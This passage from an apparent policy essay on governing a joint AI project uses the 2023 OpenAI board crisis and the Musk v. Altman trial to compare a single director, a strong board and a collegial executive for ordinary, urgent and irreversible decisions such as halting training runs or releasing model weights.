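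He told the court that he had later backed Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, denied demanding Altman's reinstatement but confirmed that Microsoft had planned to hire Altman and other staff. Those plans made the employees' threat believable.

Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not tried to deceive the board. Musk's case concerned OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, so the court did not have to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

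The law firm WilmerHale had already reviewed the dismissal for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning important parties, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and that they had not expected to destabilise the company. The new board had an interest in a finding that let it keep its chief executive, but the account of the old board's haste is plausible, since the old board was plainly unprepared for what followed.

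The old board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but it lacked the support of the employees and of the investor that could hire them. Better preparation might have helped, though nobody can know whether it would have kept 747 people from signing. The revolt does not prove that Altman personally dominated the organisation, because employees who defy a board can be protecting a bad leader or protecting the organisation from a rash decision.

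Staff at a joint project with a monopoly would have no comparable employer to join, which would give its board an advantage that OpenAI's board lacked. Automation could help the board or the director. If AI did most of the work, a walkout would matter less, and whoever the AI systems continued to obey would win a dispute. If the director's passwords still worked for even a few days after dismissal, the director might use them to keep control. The power to dismiss the director should therefore include the power to cut off the director's access at the same moment, through people the director did not appoint.

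### Ordinary, urgent and irreversible decisions

The table compares the three basic designs, assuming that the board and the college each have nine members and require six votes for irreversible steps.

| Decision | Single head with wide discretion | Single head under a strong board | College with a chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, such as dividing computing power among teams | Fast, with no outside check | Fast, with checks afterwards | Slower, unless members decide alone in their own fields |
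| Urgent, such as halting a training run | Minutes, but nobody can overrule a bad order | Minutes, with a prompt review by the board | Minutes if some members are always on call |
| Irreversible, such as releasing model weights | One person is enough | Six board members must agree | Six members must agree |

A director under a strong board can still gain a lot of power through ordinary decisions that seem too minor for a vote. A director who gives loyal teams the most computing power and the earliest access to new models, for example, may be hard to remove a year later. Auditors can spot the pattern, though perhaps too late. A collegial executive can put different members in charge of computing, security and access to models, so that nobody controls all three. This works only if the members scrutinize how the others run their areas, which members of national cabinets are often reluctant to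 do.

Urgent decisions are easier to make safe if the rules for stopping work differ from the rules for restarting it. An employee who used the emergency halt that Hastings-Woodhouse describes might have to justify it to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would reach the board a few hours later. Only the board could decide whether to resume, and it would need a supermajority. A malicious employee could use the halt for sabotage, so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers letting staff only request one, which would reduce that risk but be slower in a real emergency.

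Any of the three designs could adopt that rule, but a single head with wide discretion could also overrule the employee and restart the run. The other two designs need members who can respond at short notice. It should be possible to inform them quickly. In 1959 the United States government introduced a system for urgent intelligence warnings, and within a year it had cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Reaching a decision takes longer, but the European Central Bank's Governing Council approved its pandemic bond purchases by telephone in one evening.

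A single head has an advantage in emergencies that call for starting something, such as using a new model against a cyberattack. A board or college could authorise a few such steps in advance, for a day or two at most, and require a vote to continue them. It should not do this for any step that cannot be undone, because a later vote would come too late.

A strong board and a college can use the same voting rule for irreversible decisions. They then differ in what their members know and who can put pressure on them. Part-time board members depend more on the director's papers, so misleading papers could deceive all of them. Full-time members of a college can see more for themselves, but they work every day with a chair who may control their careers.

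A collegial executive is the hardest design for one person to take control of if different governments appoint its members, the chair cannot dismiss or reassign them, and they have their own sources of information. Without those conditions, an independently appointed board is safer.
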